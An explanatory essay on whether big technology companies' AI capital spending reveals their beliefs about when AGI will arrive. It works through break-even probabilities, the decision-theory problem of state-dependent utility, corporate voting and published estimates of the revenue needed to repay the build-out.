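# Separating Beliefs from Risk Attitudes and Constraints When Reading AI Investment

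## What AI spending is said to reveal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive. Forecasters have tried surveys of researchers, prediction markets and extrapolations of computing power, while some analysts look at spending instead. Over the past four years, a handful of technology companies have sharply raised their capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run computing on the largest scale: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Companies seldom spend hundreds of billions of dollars without careful thought, so the amount looks like evidence of what they expect.

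In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), the venture investor David Cahn asked readers to imagine a "market-implied AGI probability" that depends on total data-centre capex, and to compare it with a "science-implied" probability based on scientists' reasoning. He thought the two were diverging, because prominent researchers were pushing back their AGI dates while plans for new data centres had grown to 100 or even 250 gigawatts. His premise was that "Nothing short of AGI will be enough to justify the investments now being proposed".

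*The biggest bet in history* (2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, opens with the blunter claim that the hyperscalers have staked so much on AI that they must sincerely expect AGI soon. Its author estimates that the hardware must earn about $670 billion a year, doubts that anything short of a transformed economy could pay that much, and infers that the finance departments behind the purchases "probably ALSO believe that AGI is coming soon". Neither Cahn nor the post gives a number for the probability.

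Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) are more wary of the same signal in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND. They call the companies' investment "an implicit forecast" and take it seriously because the companies are risking their own money. They also note that earlier AI booms were far smaller. Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s wave, received roughly $500 million over a decade.

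They also have reservations. The biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions about AGI, so the predictions and the spending reinforce each other, and an analyst who counts both as evidence may be counting one opinion twice. Companies may also spend because they fear that a rival will reach AGI first, however likely they think AGI is. And hyperscalers have few other investments that look as attractive, so part of the total may reflect which companies have cash to invest.

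Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models had all shifted toward earlier dates by early 2026, so the gap Cahn saw in 2025 may have narrowed. Whether anyone can compute the first of his two probabilities depends on what the spending consists of.

### The size of the spending

The table gives the 2026 capex guidance, in billions of dollars, for four of the five hyperscalers. Charles Fitzgerald, who tracks the companies' earnings reports, collected the figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

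| Company | Guidance in January | Guidance in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (an estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

In February, Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) projected about $50 billion for Oracle, which would bring the five companies' total to about $780 billion. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release, nearing half a trillion dollars* put the five companies' growth at 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and extending that trend gave a similar $770 billion for 2026. The pace of spending is still rising. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, adds SpaceX to the five and finds the six companies spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter.

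Cahn applied his AGI explanation only to companies such as Oracle and Meta. He said Microsoft and Amazon seemed to be pursuing wider adoption of existing AI. Those two companies now account for $390 billion of the table's total, more than half. If his description of them still holds, his AGI explanation doesn't apply to most of the spending in the table. Amazon's statements to shareholders fit his description. On its October earnings call, it forecast growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028 for AWS, its cloud-computing business. Fitzgerald heard no mention of superintelligence on that call or on Alphabet's. A company may still have hopes that it doesn't mention on an earnings call.

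Contracts for later years are larger still. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites a Bloomberg count from the end of October that puts the five hyperscalers' future commitments above $3 trillion, with $1.3 trillion in lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet's share exceeds $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure of a year before. Meta's exceeds $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, with payments over as long as 30 years. A 30-year lease is weak evidence that a company expects AGI soon, since it would suit a company that expected AGI in 2028 as well as one that expected it in 2050.

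Morgan Stanley reached a similar number with a different method. According to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026), the bank counted about $3 trillion of AI infrastructure commitments that seven companies, including Nvidia, keep off their balance sheets, and another $770 billion of debt and leases on their balance sheets. Morgan Stanley's count and the earlier one must cover many of the same contracts, so adding them together would count those contracts twice.

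Not all of this money is for AI, and the companies do not report AI capex as a separate line. Amazon's $220 billion is mostly for AI but also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates, but posts solid sales gains* (2026). In the third quarter, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion, about 65%, and many AWS customers want ordinary computing. Alphabet attributes the vast majority of its capex to technical infrastructure that supports AI. The $3 trillion of commitments includes consumer devices at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon.

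National accounts allow a rougher check. Klein calculates that American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, against a steady average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. As a share of GDP, spending before the boom was therefore already about half its present level. Goldman Sachs, which estimates AI investment alone, puts it at 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 and 2.5% in 2027. It adds that the build-outs of earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at between 2% and 5% of GDP, so investment on this scale has happened before for technologies short of AGI.

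Capex can also change when expectations about AI have not. Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the main reason was the higher cost of memory chips. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. An analyst who put those changes into a formula for the market-implied probability of AGI would conclude, without basis, that Amazon had become more confident and Microsoft less so.

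### From a purchase to a probability

Cahn and the LessWrong post rely on a form of revealed preference, the principle that choices show what people want more reliably than their words do. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study consumers. If a shopper can afford either tea or coffee and buys the tea, her choice shows that she preferred tea on that occasion.

Inferring beliefs from preferences requires observing a bet. Suppose someone pays 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If she cares only about how much money she makes on average, she must think the chance of rain is at least 30%. A data centre is a similar bet, except that the money comes back over several years and some of it comes back even if the bet fails.

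Present value deals with the delay. A dollar today can earn interest, so it is worth more than a dollar next year. The present value of a future payment is the sum that would grow into that payment if someone put it in a safe asset now:

present value = payment ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years

At a safe interest rate of 4%, a payment of 487 in five years has a present value of 400. Companies often discount at a higher rate, which combines a charge for waiting with one for risk. The safe rate covers only the waiting and leaves risk to be treated separately.

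Expected value accounts for the uncertainty by averaging the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-four chance of 400, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 100.

In an invented example, a company can spend 100 on a data centre. If AGI arrives while the hardware is in use, the data centre returns 400. If it does not, ordinary demand for computing still brings in 60. Both returns are present values at the safe interest rate, after running costs. Alphabet gives its servers and networking equipment useful lives of about six years, so the higher return on servers depends on AGI arriving within roughly that time, though the buildings that house them last from seven to 40 years.

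Write p for the company's belief, meaning the probability that it assigns to AGI arriving in time. The expected return is then

400p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 340p

and the purchase is worth making if this is at least 100. That requires 340p to be at least 40, so p must be at least 40/340, or 11.8%. This is the break-even probability, the lowest probability of the favourable outcome at which the investment is worth making.

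An observer who sees the company buy the data centre learns only that p is at least 11.8%. The company would place the same order whether it gave AGI a 12%, 50% or 95% chance, with expected returns of just under 101, 230 and 383 respectively. Had the company declined, the observer would have learned that p was no higher than 11.8%.

Cahn's premise that only AGI can justify the spending is true in the data-centre example, since a return of 60 without AGI does not cover the cost of 100. Yet a company that thinks AGI will probably not arrive in time should still buy. Even if the data centre were worthless without AGI, the break-even probability would be 100/400, or 25%, which is still less than even odds. So when the return from AGI is large enough, a company can make an investment that only AGI would justify without believing that AGI is likely. If ordinary demand alone returned 100 or more,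 the company should buy even with p at zero. Amazon says that $220 billion will not give it enough capacity to meet this year's demand, which suggests that some hyperscaler investment may be of this kind.

Higher total spending does not by itself imply a stronger belief either. Ten such data centres cost 1,000 and return 4,000 with AGI or 600 without it, so the break-even probability is still 11.8%. Cahn's market-implied probability rises with total capex only if each additional data centre earns less than the one before. That is plausible, because ordinary demand for computing is limited. If the last data centre built would still return 400 with AGI but only 20 without it, its break-even probability is 80/380, or 21%. To calculate this, the analyst needs to know how returns fall as capacity grows, both with AGI and without it, and total capex does not provide that information.

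All these figures assume that the buyer cares only about expected value. But an extra dollar may be worth more or less to the company's owners in a world with AGI than in a world without it. The managers may have a range of probabilities in mind rather than a single one, a condition that economists call ambiguity. Lenders, chip makers and electricity suppliers may limit what the company can buy, whatever it believes. The company may also buy because its rivals are buying. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may reach different conclusions because their values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. For the same reasons, companies with quite different forecasts may make the same purchase, which makes it hard to infer their beliefs from capex.

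### Whose expectation, and of what

Even if an analyst overcame all this and recovered p exactly, p would still be only the company's opinion. A company that wrongly puts the probability of AGI at 60% will invest just as heavily as one that is right to. The LessWrong post claims only to find out what the hyperscalers believe. But Sarma and colleagues list investment among the inputs to a forecast of AGI itself, which also requires assuming that the companies are in a position to know.

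A company with money at stake has a reason to think hard, but that doesn't mean it knows when a line of research will succeed or who will profit if it does. The LessWrong post gives the example of the fibre-optic boom of the 1990s, whose investors were right about the internet but lost their money. Their spending reflected their expectations fairly well but was a poor guide to their returns.

Some hyperscalers may well know things that outsiders do not, since a company with its own AI laboratory can see results before it publishes them. But this advantage is uneven. Klein points out that Amazon and Oracle have chosen to concentrate on selling computing capacity to others, while the other companies in his group also build it for their own laboratories. Amazon is the largest spender, and its capex mainly reflects a judgment about what its customers will pay for.

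## Why one decision cannot fix a probability

The 11.8% figure in the data-centre example depends on the assumption that a dollar is worth as much to the company after AGI as it would be without AGI. If that assumption is wrong, so is the figure, and no record of the company's purchases, however long, can show whether the assumption is true. Decision theorists have known about this problem since the 1960s.

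### Probabilities from bets

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, in works published in 1931 and 1937, defined a person's probability for an event by the odds at which she would bet on it. By this definition, her probability of rain is the highest price she would pay for the one-dollar rain ticket described earlier. *On rereading Savage* (2021), a commentary on this tradition, points out that the definition treats money itself as the measure of value.

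Ramsey also sketched a way to measure value separately. He began with an event that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. If she prefers one prize to another but does not mind which goes with heads and which with tails, she must think the two sides equally likely. A prize that she finds exactly as good as an even-chance gamble between two others is halfway between them in value, and repeating this comparison builds a scale. Suppose a prize worth 30 on the scale is as good to her as a gamble that gives her a prize worth 100 if it rains and one worth 0 otherwise. Her probability of rain is then 30%, provided that the prize worth 100 is still worth 100 when it rains.

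In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage went further by starting from a person's preferences among acts, without assuming probabilities or values. An act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. If she would rather bet on rain than on a rail strike for the same prize, she thinks rain is more likely. Two of his postulates keep this method consistent. One requires that her preference between two consequences stay the same whatever happens. The other requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she bets on.

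Savage proved from these and a few other postulates that she acts as if she had a probability for each event and a utility function that gives each consequence a value, and always chose the act with the highest expected utility. He also proved that there is only one such set of probabilities. But this is true only if the same utility function applies in every state, and her choices cannot establish that it does.

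### The husband's bet

In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), the game theorist Robert Aumann illustrated the objection with a story. A man loves his wife very much, and she needs an operation that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He is offered a choice between winning $100 if she survives and winning $100 if a coin lands heads. He may well choose the first, because $100 would mean little to him if she died. Someone using Savage's method would wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably live.

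Savage replied that the story misdescribed the consequences, which should be "$100 and she is alive" and "$100 and she is dead" rather than plain sums of money. But he conceded that "the problem is serious" and said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (Tsakas, 2023, *Belief identification by proxy*).

Some versions of the husband's problem would show up in his choices. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines that the husband would become more cautious as a widower, so that the utility of a sum would be its square root instead of the sum itself. He can bet on his wife's death, which he thinks is 50% likely, or on an unusually good recovery, which he thinks is 10% likely. For a prize of $100 he chooses the recovery, because 10% of 100 is 10 and 50% of √100 is 5. For a prize of $9 he chooses her death, because 50% of √9 is 1.5 and 10% of 9 is 0.9.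 His choice of event changes with the prize, so an observer can tell that something is wrong.

Now suppose that each dollar would be worth half as much to him if she died. He gives her a one-half chance of survival, and his choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, but the observer calculates from his bets that he gives her a two-thirds chance. If money would be worth nothing to him after her death, the observer concludes that he thinks her death is impossible. The observer cannot detect either error from his bets.

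### The proof in two states

The general result takes a few lines of algebra. As before, p is the company's belief that AGI will arrive in time. Consider a plan that leaves the company with x dollars if it does and y dollars if it does not. Write u(x) for the utility of x dollars after AGI and v(y) for the utility of y dollars without it. Then

value of the plan = p × u(x) + (1 − p) × v(y)

Pick any positive number k. Multiply p by k and divide u by k. The two changes cancel, so every plan keeps its value.

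The numbers kp and 1 − p no longer add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Divide both by their total, T = kp + 1 − p. The new probability of AGI is

p′ = kp ÷ T

and the new probability of no AGI is (1 − p) ÷ T. This last step divides the value of every plan by the same positive number, so the best plan is still the best and the ranking of all the others stays the same.

A company with belief p′ and utilities u/k and v therefore makes the same choices as the original company. Since k can be any positive number, p′ can be any number between 0 and 1, as long as p is not 0 or 1.

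In the data-centre example, the break-even probability is 40/340, or 2/17 (11.8%). If k = 2, the total T is 4/17 + 15/17 = 19/17, and the new probability is 4/19 (21.1%). So a company that gives AGI an 11.8% chance and values all dollars equally will agree about every possible purchase with a company that gives AGI a 21.1% chance and values a dollar after AGI at half as much. An analyst could not tell them apart by watching more of their purchases. Baccelli concludes that the only safe inference about belief is that a person gives an event a probability above zero if her choices show that she cares what she gets in that event.

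Inferring a probability from one decision can produce a very large error. Tsakas imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, she must think he has a 10% chance.

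Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, applied the argument to investment. The economist Kenneth Arrow had shown that a risk-averse investor will put some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return exceeds that of a safe one. Calculating an expected return requires probabilities, but the investor's choices are compatible with many sets of them. To select one set, Karni and Schmeidler fixed the value of an extra dollar, at the investor's present wealth, at 1 in every state and adjusted the probabilities to match. The adjusted probabilities correctly predict whether she will invest, but they need not be her beliefs, and they can change when her wealth changes.

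### The state weight

A probability adjusted in this way, through multiplication by the value of money in that outcome, is called a risk-neutral probability. The break-even figure of 11.8% is an example. To turn it into a belief, an analyst needs the state weight, which is how much an extra dollar is worth to the decision-maker if AGI arrives, relative to an extra dollar if it does not.

A company that does not buy the data centre can keep its 100 in a safe asset and have it in either outcome. Buying therefore gains the company 300 if AGI arrives and loses it 40 if it does not. With a state weight of w, the purchase is worth making if

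p × w × 300 ≥ (1 − p) × 40

Dividing both sides by 300w(1 − p) gives

p ÷ (1 − p) ≥ (40 ÷ 300) ÷ w

The left side is the odds of AGI, the probability that it arrives divided by the probability that it does not. On the right, 40/300 is the odds that correspond to 11.8%. The same conversion works for any investment with these two outcomes:

odds of the belief = risk-neutral odds ÷ state weight

| State weight | Break-even belief |
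|---|---|
| 1/10 | 57.1% |
| 1/4 | 34.8% |
| 1/2 | 21.1% |
| 1 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1.3% |

The conversion treats w as fixed, which is reasonable for one data centre. But a company that commits hundreds of billions of dollars changes how rich it will be in each outcome, so w may differ between its first data centre and its last.

Changes over time are easier to interpret than levels. If the weight stays the same, then when the risk-neutral odds double, the odds the company assigns to AGI have also doubled, whatever the weight is. An analyst who cannot tell how likely a company thinks AGI is might still be able to tell that it has become more confident. But news that makes AGI seem closer may also change how useful people expect money to be afterwards, which would change the weight.

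### Money after AGI

For most business decisions, a weight near 1 is a fair guess. Whether a new supermarket succeeds, for example, has almost no effect on what its owners can do with a dollar. AGI could make a dollar much more or much less valuable. A dollar might buy far more if AGI made most goods cheap or produced medical treatments that nobody can buy today. It might also matter more because people who could no longer earn a wage would have to live on what they owned. But the owners of a successful AI company might already be so rich that another dollar made no difference to them, or governments might tax most of the gains away.

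OpenAI once warned investors, in the operating agreement of the subsidiary that took their money, to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", as the nonprofit-law scholar Rose Chan Loui recalled in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The reason, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, was that nobody could be sure "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The hyperscaler Microsoft invested through that subsidiary. OpenAI has since replaced the arrangement with ordinary stock, and its *Our structure*, which describes the new terms, has no such warning.

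The same passage quotes a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a company that built AGI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". That is mainly a claim about the size of the return, but a larger return can also lower the weight on each dollar. If the data centre returned 4,000 with AGI instead of 400, the break-even belief would fall to about 1%. But it would stay at 11.8% if the extra wealth made each dollar worth only a thirteenth as much to the data centre's owners.

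AGI might also go badly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to list their risks when they go public, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect. But in such a catastrophe money would mean nothing to a shareholder, as in the husband's case. Suppose a buyer thinks that AGI, if it arrives, has a one-in-four chance of making money worthless and would otherwise leave its value unchanged. Her average weight is then 3/4, and her break-even belief rises to 15.1%. So a company that feared AGI and expected it soon might invest no more than one that doubted AGI would come.

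### Ways out and what they cost

The usual response is to assume that the weight is 1. This is harmless if the aim is only to predict what a company will buy, because every combination of belief and weight that fits its choices gives the same predictions. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, objects that people often want to know a belief for another purpose. For example, an investor may ask what a property expert thinks about house prices to make her own decision, without caring whether the expert buys a house. Anyone who reads capex as a forecast of AGI is in the investor's position, so assuming a weight of 1 without evidence can be a serious mistake.

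Savage's redescription has a different problem. If the consequences are "$100 and she is alive" and "$100 and she is dead", his theory requires the husband to rank acts that deliver "$100 and she is alive" even in states where she has died. Baccelli objects that such acts are impossible. He adds that the redescription rules out from the start any case in which the value of money depends on the state.

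In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), Karni and Schmeidler proposed measuring utility separately from belief. The analyst asks the husband to rank imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities, such as a 70% chance that his wife lives and he has $50 and a 30% chance that she dies and he has $100. Because the probabilities are given, his own belief doesn't affect his ranking. The analyst learns how much he values money in each state and can then work out his belief from his real bets. But nobody can make him choose between his wife's survival and her death, so the analyst has to trust what he says. Baccelli argues that when the person cannot influence the event, every complete solution must similarly go beyond real choices.

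A hyperscaler, though, may be able to bring AGI forward by adding more computing. The economist Jacques Drèze showed that a person's attempts to affect an outcome can help separate her beliefs from her values. But an analyst would then need to know how much the company thinks its own spending changes the probability, which is also unknown.

Tsakas (2023) proposes a method that uses only bets on a second event, which he calls a proxy. In his example, the paralysed husband enters a trial with a 50% chance of receiving a drug and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. His wife makes two bets on whether he received the drug, one that counts only if he recovers and one that counts only if he does not. Because each bet pays out within a single outcome, the value she places on money in that outcome cancels out.

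Suppose her bets show that she would put the chance that he had the drug at 80% if he recovered and 40% if he did not. The overall chance that he had the drug is known to be 50%, so she must put his chance of recovery at 25%, since 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that he had the drug and recovered (80% of 25%), which leaves a 5% chance that he had the placebo and recovered. He had a 50% chance of getting the placebo, so her probability that he recovers without the drug is 5/50, or 10%. Tsakas combines this 10% with her insurance choice to get the figure of 81 for the relative value of her dollars.

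The method replaces one assumption with others that are easier to believe. Once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she must not care which treatment he had. She must also accept the 50% figure and think that the placebo does nothing. Her choices could sometimes refute these assumptions but never confirm them.

A proxy for AGI is harder to find. The success of a new chip design is a poor proxy because a company would care about it with or without AGI. Another of Tsakas's proxies, a forecast that is equally likely to come from an expert or a charlatan, might work better. Executives could bet on the forecast's source twice, once for the case where AGI arrives and once for the case where it doesn't. But someone would have to persuade them to take part, and nothing in a capital budget resembles such a bet. Executives who expected money to be worthless after AGI would also have no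 reason to bet carefully on that case.

A simpler test shows only whether a reported probability is too high or too low. In Tsakas (2021), *Identification of misreported beliefs*, the experimenter first asks for a probability, with a prize that rewards accuracy, and then offers a choice between two coin tosses. The first toss has two possible outcomes: it pays the prize and makes the event more likely, or it does neither. The second always does exactly one of the two. A person who values money more when the event happens will choose the first toss, and her reported probability will be too high. For AGI, the test would show whether an executive's state weight was above or below 1.

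These proposals all need evidence that capex does not supply. *Economic Data Engineering* (Caplin, 2016) argues that economists should design such data, including surveys that ask people for their probabilities.

### Whose belief a company's choice expresses

Ramsey and Savage wrote about one person with one set of beliefs and values. At a hyperscaler, executives propose a data centre, the board approves it and shareholders own the results. Suppose three directors vote on the data centre in the example, each with her own belief and state weight.

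| Director | Belief | State weight | Weighted expected gain | Expected loss | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1/4 | 22.5 | 28.0 | Against |
| B | 12% | 1 | 36.0 | 35.2 | For |
| C | 8% | 2 | 48.0 | 36.8 | For |

The company buys, even though the director who most expects AGI votes against. An analyst who assumed a weight of 1 would conclude that the company's belief was at least 11.8%, but one of the two directors who voted to buy has a belief of 8%. Majority votes can also be cyclic, with plan X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. Such choices break Savage's postulates, so no single probability and utility function could account for them.

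A company acts more like one person when its founder controls most of the votes. But the state weight is then the founder's own, and a very rich founder may care less about another dollar than about being the one who built AGI. If managers aim only to raise the share price, their purchases will follow investors' beliefs and weights, and their own opinion of AGI may hardly matter.

AI laboratories add another complication because their owners and directors may want different things. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI's business when the company restructured in October 2025, but it appoints the whole board. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests with "the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to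 watch* (2026). A director who takes that duty seriously may value a dollar after AGI very differently than a shareholder would.

The laboratories' beliefs affect hyperscaler capex through the orders they place. Mills reports that Anthropic alone has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and that some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. A hyperscaler can build a data centre to fill such an order without having an opinion about AGI, as long as it believes the laboratory will pay.

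## From capital spending to required revenue

A data centre has to earn back its cost, whoever orders it. Most analysts of AI capital spending therefore start by calculating required revenue, the yearly sales needed for a given amount of spending to earn its required return. Some then treat the result as the companies' own forecast. Published estimates range from $300 billion to $6 trillion a year, mostly because the analysts count different things.

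### The user cost of hardware

Computing hardware loses value every year, partly through wear but mainly because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. This loss is depreciation. At 25% a year, hardware that cost 100 is worth 75 after one year and about 56 after two. A company that keeps buying therefore owns less than the sum of its purchases:

stock this year = stock last year × (1 − depreciation rate) + new purchases

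Each year the stock must earn enough to replace the value it loses and to pay a return on the money tied up in it. Economists call this amount the user cost, and the standard formula goes back to Dale Jorgenson's work in the 1960s:

user cost = stock × (required return + depreciation rate)

Suppose the data centre in the example depreciates at 25% and its owner requires a 15% return. It must earn 40 in its first year. It is then worth 75, so it must earn 30 in its second year, then 22.5, and so on. Discounted at 15% a year, these earnings add up to exactly 100, the purchase price. (The 15% includes a charge for risk, unlike the safe rate behind the example's returns of 400 and 60.)

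The owner also has to pay for electricity and staff, so sales must be higher than the user cost:

required revenue = user cost ÷ share of revenue left after running costs

### The LessWrong post's arithmetic

The author of the LessWrong post counts about $2.45 trillion of purchases by the five hyperscalers from 2024 to 2027. With depreciation at 25% a year, nearly $800 billion of that value disappears before the build-out ends, which leaves a stock of about $1.67 trillion. The author takes a required return of 15% from Wachter and Wachter, two economists who have built a fuller model of AI investment. The user cost is then

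$1.67 trillion × (15% + 25%) = about $667 billion a year

Of this, $417 billion replaces lost value and $250 billion is the return.

To judge how much AI use the required $667 billion in revenue would take, the author compares it with US wages for work that is within the cognitive ability of current AI, needs little physical effort and faces no regulatory barrier. Those wages total about $8.46 trillion a year, or 59% of the country's wage bill, and the required revenue is about 8% of them. Employers would not buy AI if it cost them everything it saved, so vendors can keep only part of the savings. If vendors keep a third, the savings must equal 24% of those wages.

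If AI halves the labour that a task needs, employers would have to use it for about 47% of the eligible work to achieve a 24% saving. If it saves only a quarter of the labour, they would have to use it for nearly all of that work.

The author also tries a required return of 8% and depreciation of 15%, together 23%. Slower depreciation leaves a larger stock, roughly $2.1 trillion, so the requirement falls only to between $480 billion and $500 billion, compared with $384 billion if the stock were unchanged. The savings fall to about 17% of eligible wages.

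The share that vendors keep matters more than either rate:

| Share of savings that vendors keep | Savings needed for $667 billion | Savings needed for $490 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16% | 12% |
| 1/3 | 24% | 17% |
| 1/5 | 39% | 29% |
| 1/10 | 79% | 58% |
| 2.2% | 358% | 263% |

The last row uses the economist William Nordhaus's estimate, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), of the share of innovation's total benefit that innovators captured in American business between 1948 and 2001. At that share, the hyperscalers could not recover their money even if AI did all the eligible work for nothing. The post's author concludes that a one-third share is generous.

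Nordhaus's figure is a poor guide to what customers will pay for computing. The benefit of an innovation is what remains after production costs, which include data centres. Airline passengers keep most of the benefit of fast travel, but their fares still have to cover the aircraft. Competition among AI vendors would push prices towards cost, which over the long run includes a return on the hardware. Prices can stay below that level for years if companies have built too much, as the owners of fibre-optic networks found.

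Two other choices make the requirement look harder to meet than it is. The author counts only American wages, although the hyperscalers sell all over the world, and leaves out the money Meta and Alphabet can earn from AI through advertising, without replacing anyone's work. The author also overstates the contrast with Daron Acemoglu, putting the gap at about 50 times. Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise total factor productivity, or output for given amounts of labour and capital, by about 0.5% to 0.7% over ten years. In the post, 24% of 59% of wages is 14% of all wages, so the gap on its own economy-wide comparison is 20 to 28 times, which is still very large.

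### Other estimates

Cahn has used a simpler rule since 2023 and restates it in *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026). He takes the yearly rate of Nvidia's data-centre sales and doubles it to include buildings, power and other equipment. He then doubles it again so that the hyperscaler and the AI company it serves can earn a 50% margin. The rule gave a required revenue of $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024, $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026.

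Each of these figures is the amount that end customers must pay over the whole life of one year's hardware, not the amount they must pay each year. Cahn puts the total for all the hardware bought since the launch of ChatGPT at roughly $3 trillion. His rule is fairly lenient, because it includes no separate charge for the time investors wait to be repaid. With a 15% return and 25% depreciation, the hyperscaler would have to earn $1.2 trillion on $750 billion of capex over the hardware's life, not counting the AI company's own costs.

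JPMorgan estimates that AI investment needs $650 billion a year in revenue to earn a 10% return. J.P. Morgan Asset Management (2026), in *How is AI being monetized?*, cites this figure from the bank's November 2025 research report and equates it to $35 a month from every iPhone user. According to OODA Loop's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*, the figure covers the investments that companies are expected to make through 2030. J.P. Morgan Asset Management also cites estimates that the build-out could exceed $5 trillion. If the $650 billion had to support that much capital at once, a 10% return would take $500 billion and leave only 3% of the capital for depreciation and running costs. That is far too little to cover those costs for chips, so the bank must have applied its 10% to a smaller stock of capital or spread the return over a very long period.

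Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, explains that the consulting firm Bain expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031 and assumes that capex is about 25% of industry revenue, as it has tended to be among cloud providers. Dividing $1.5 trillion by 25% gives $6 trillion in required annual revenue. Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025) had put the requirement for 2030 at $2 trillion. Tom's Hardware's *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth* reports that the earlier figure rested on $500 billion of yearly spending, which is the same 25%, so the requirement tripled in a year only because the capex forecast did.

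Bain expects existing kinds of AI product to bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion by 2031, mostly from businesses. It finds about $1.5 trillion of the other $4.2 trillion in chatbots that carry advertising ($100 billion to $200 billion or more), self-driving vehicles and other automation ($400 billion), and robots and simulations ($900 billion). The remaining $2.7 trillion or so would have to come from products that do not yet exist. Quinn (2026) therefore argues in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* that AI must create new sources of growth as well as raise productivity.

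The most detailed calculation comes from Goldman Sachs. In September 2026 its analysts asked what six companies (the five hyperscalers and SpaceX) would have to earn from their 2026 and 2027 AI capex, which they put at $1.73 trillion. 张, in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, lists the assumptions. Chips, servers and networks account for 70% of the spending and last five years. Land and buildings account for the rest and last 15. Capacity costs $42 billion per gigawatt to build and $836 million a year to run. 赵颖, in *高盛测算*, gives the intermediate results, from which the yearly requirement follows:

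| Component | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Profit after tax | 130 |
| Tax | 34 |
| Depreciation | 276 |
| Running costs | 34 |
| Required revenue | 474 |

That totals $1.42 trillion from 2028 to 2030. The profit line is 15% of $863 billion, which is the average capex of the two years, or half of their total. Goldman's choice is defensible because much of the hardware will have lost about half its value by 2029. But if the companies had to earn 15% on everything they spent, the yearly requirement would be about $640 billion.

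With a required return of zero, the same method gives a little over $300 billion a year. A second Goldman analyst, Ryan Hammond, got nearly the same break-even figure, according to 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026). So the lowest of the well-known estimates roughly matches Goldman's longer calculation with no return to investors.

### Why the answers differ

Dividing each requirement by the spending that it has to repay removes the differences in scale.

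| Estimate | Requirement | Spending to be repaid | Requirement per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post | $667 billion a year | $2.45 trillion, 2024–27 | 27 cents a year |
| Goldman Sachs | $474 billion a year | $1.73 trillion, 2026–27 | 27 cents a year |
| JPMorgan | $650 billion a year | Perhaps $5 trillion, through 2030 | 13 cents a year |
| Cahn | $1.5 trillion in all | $750 billion, 2026 | $2 over the hardware's life |
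| Bain | $6 trillion a year | $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | $4 a year per dollar of yearly capex |

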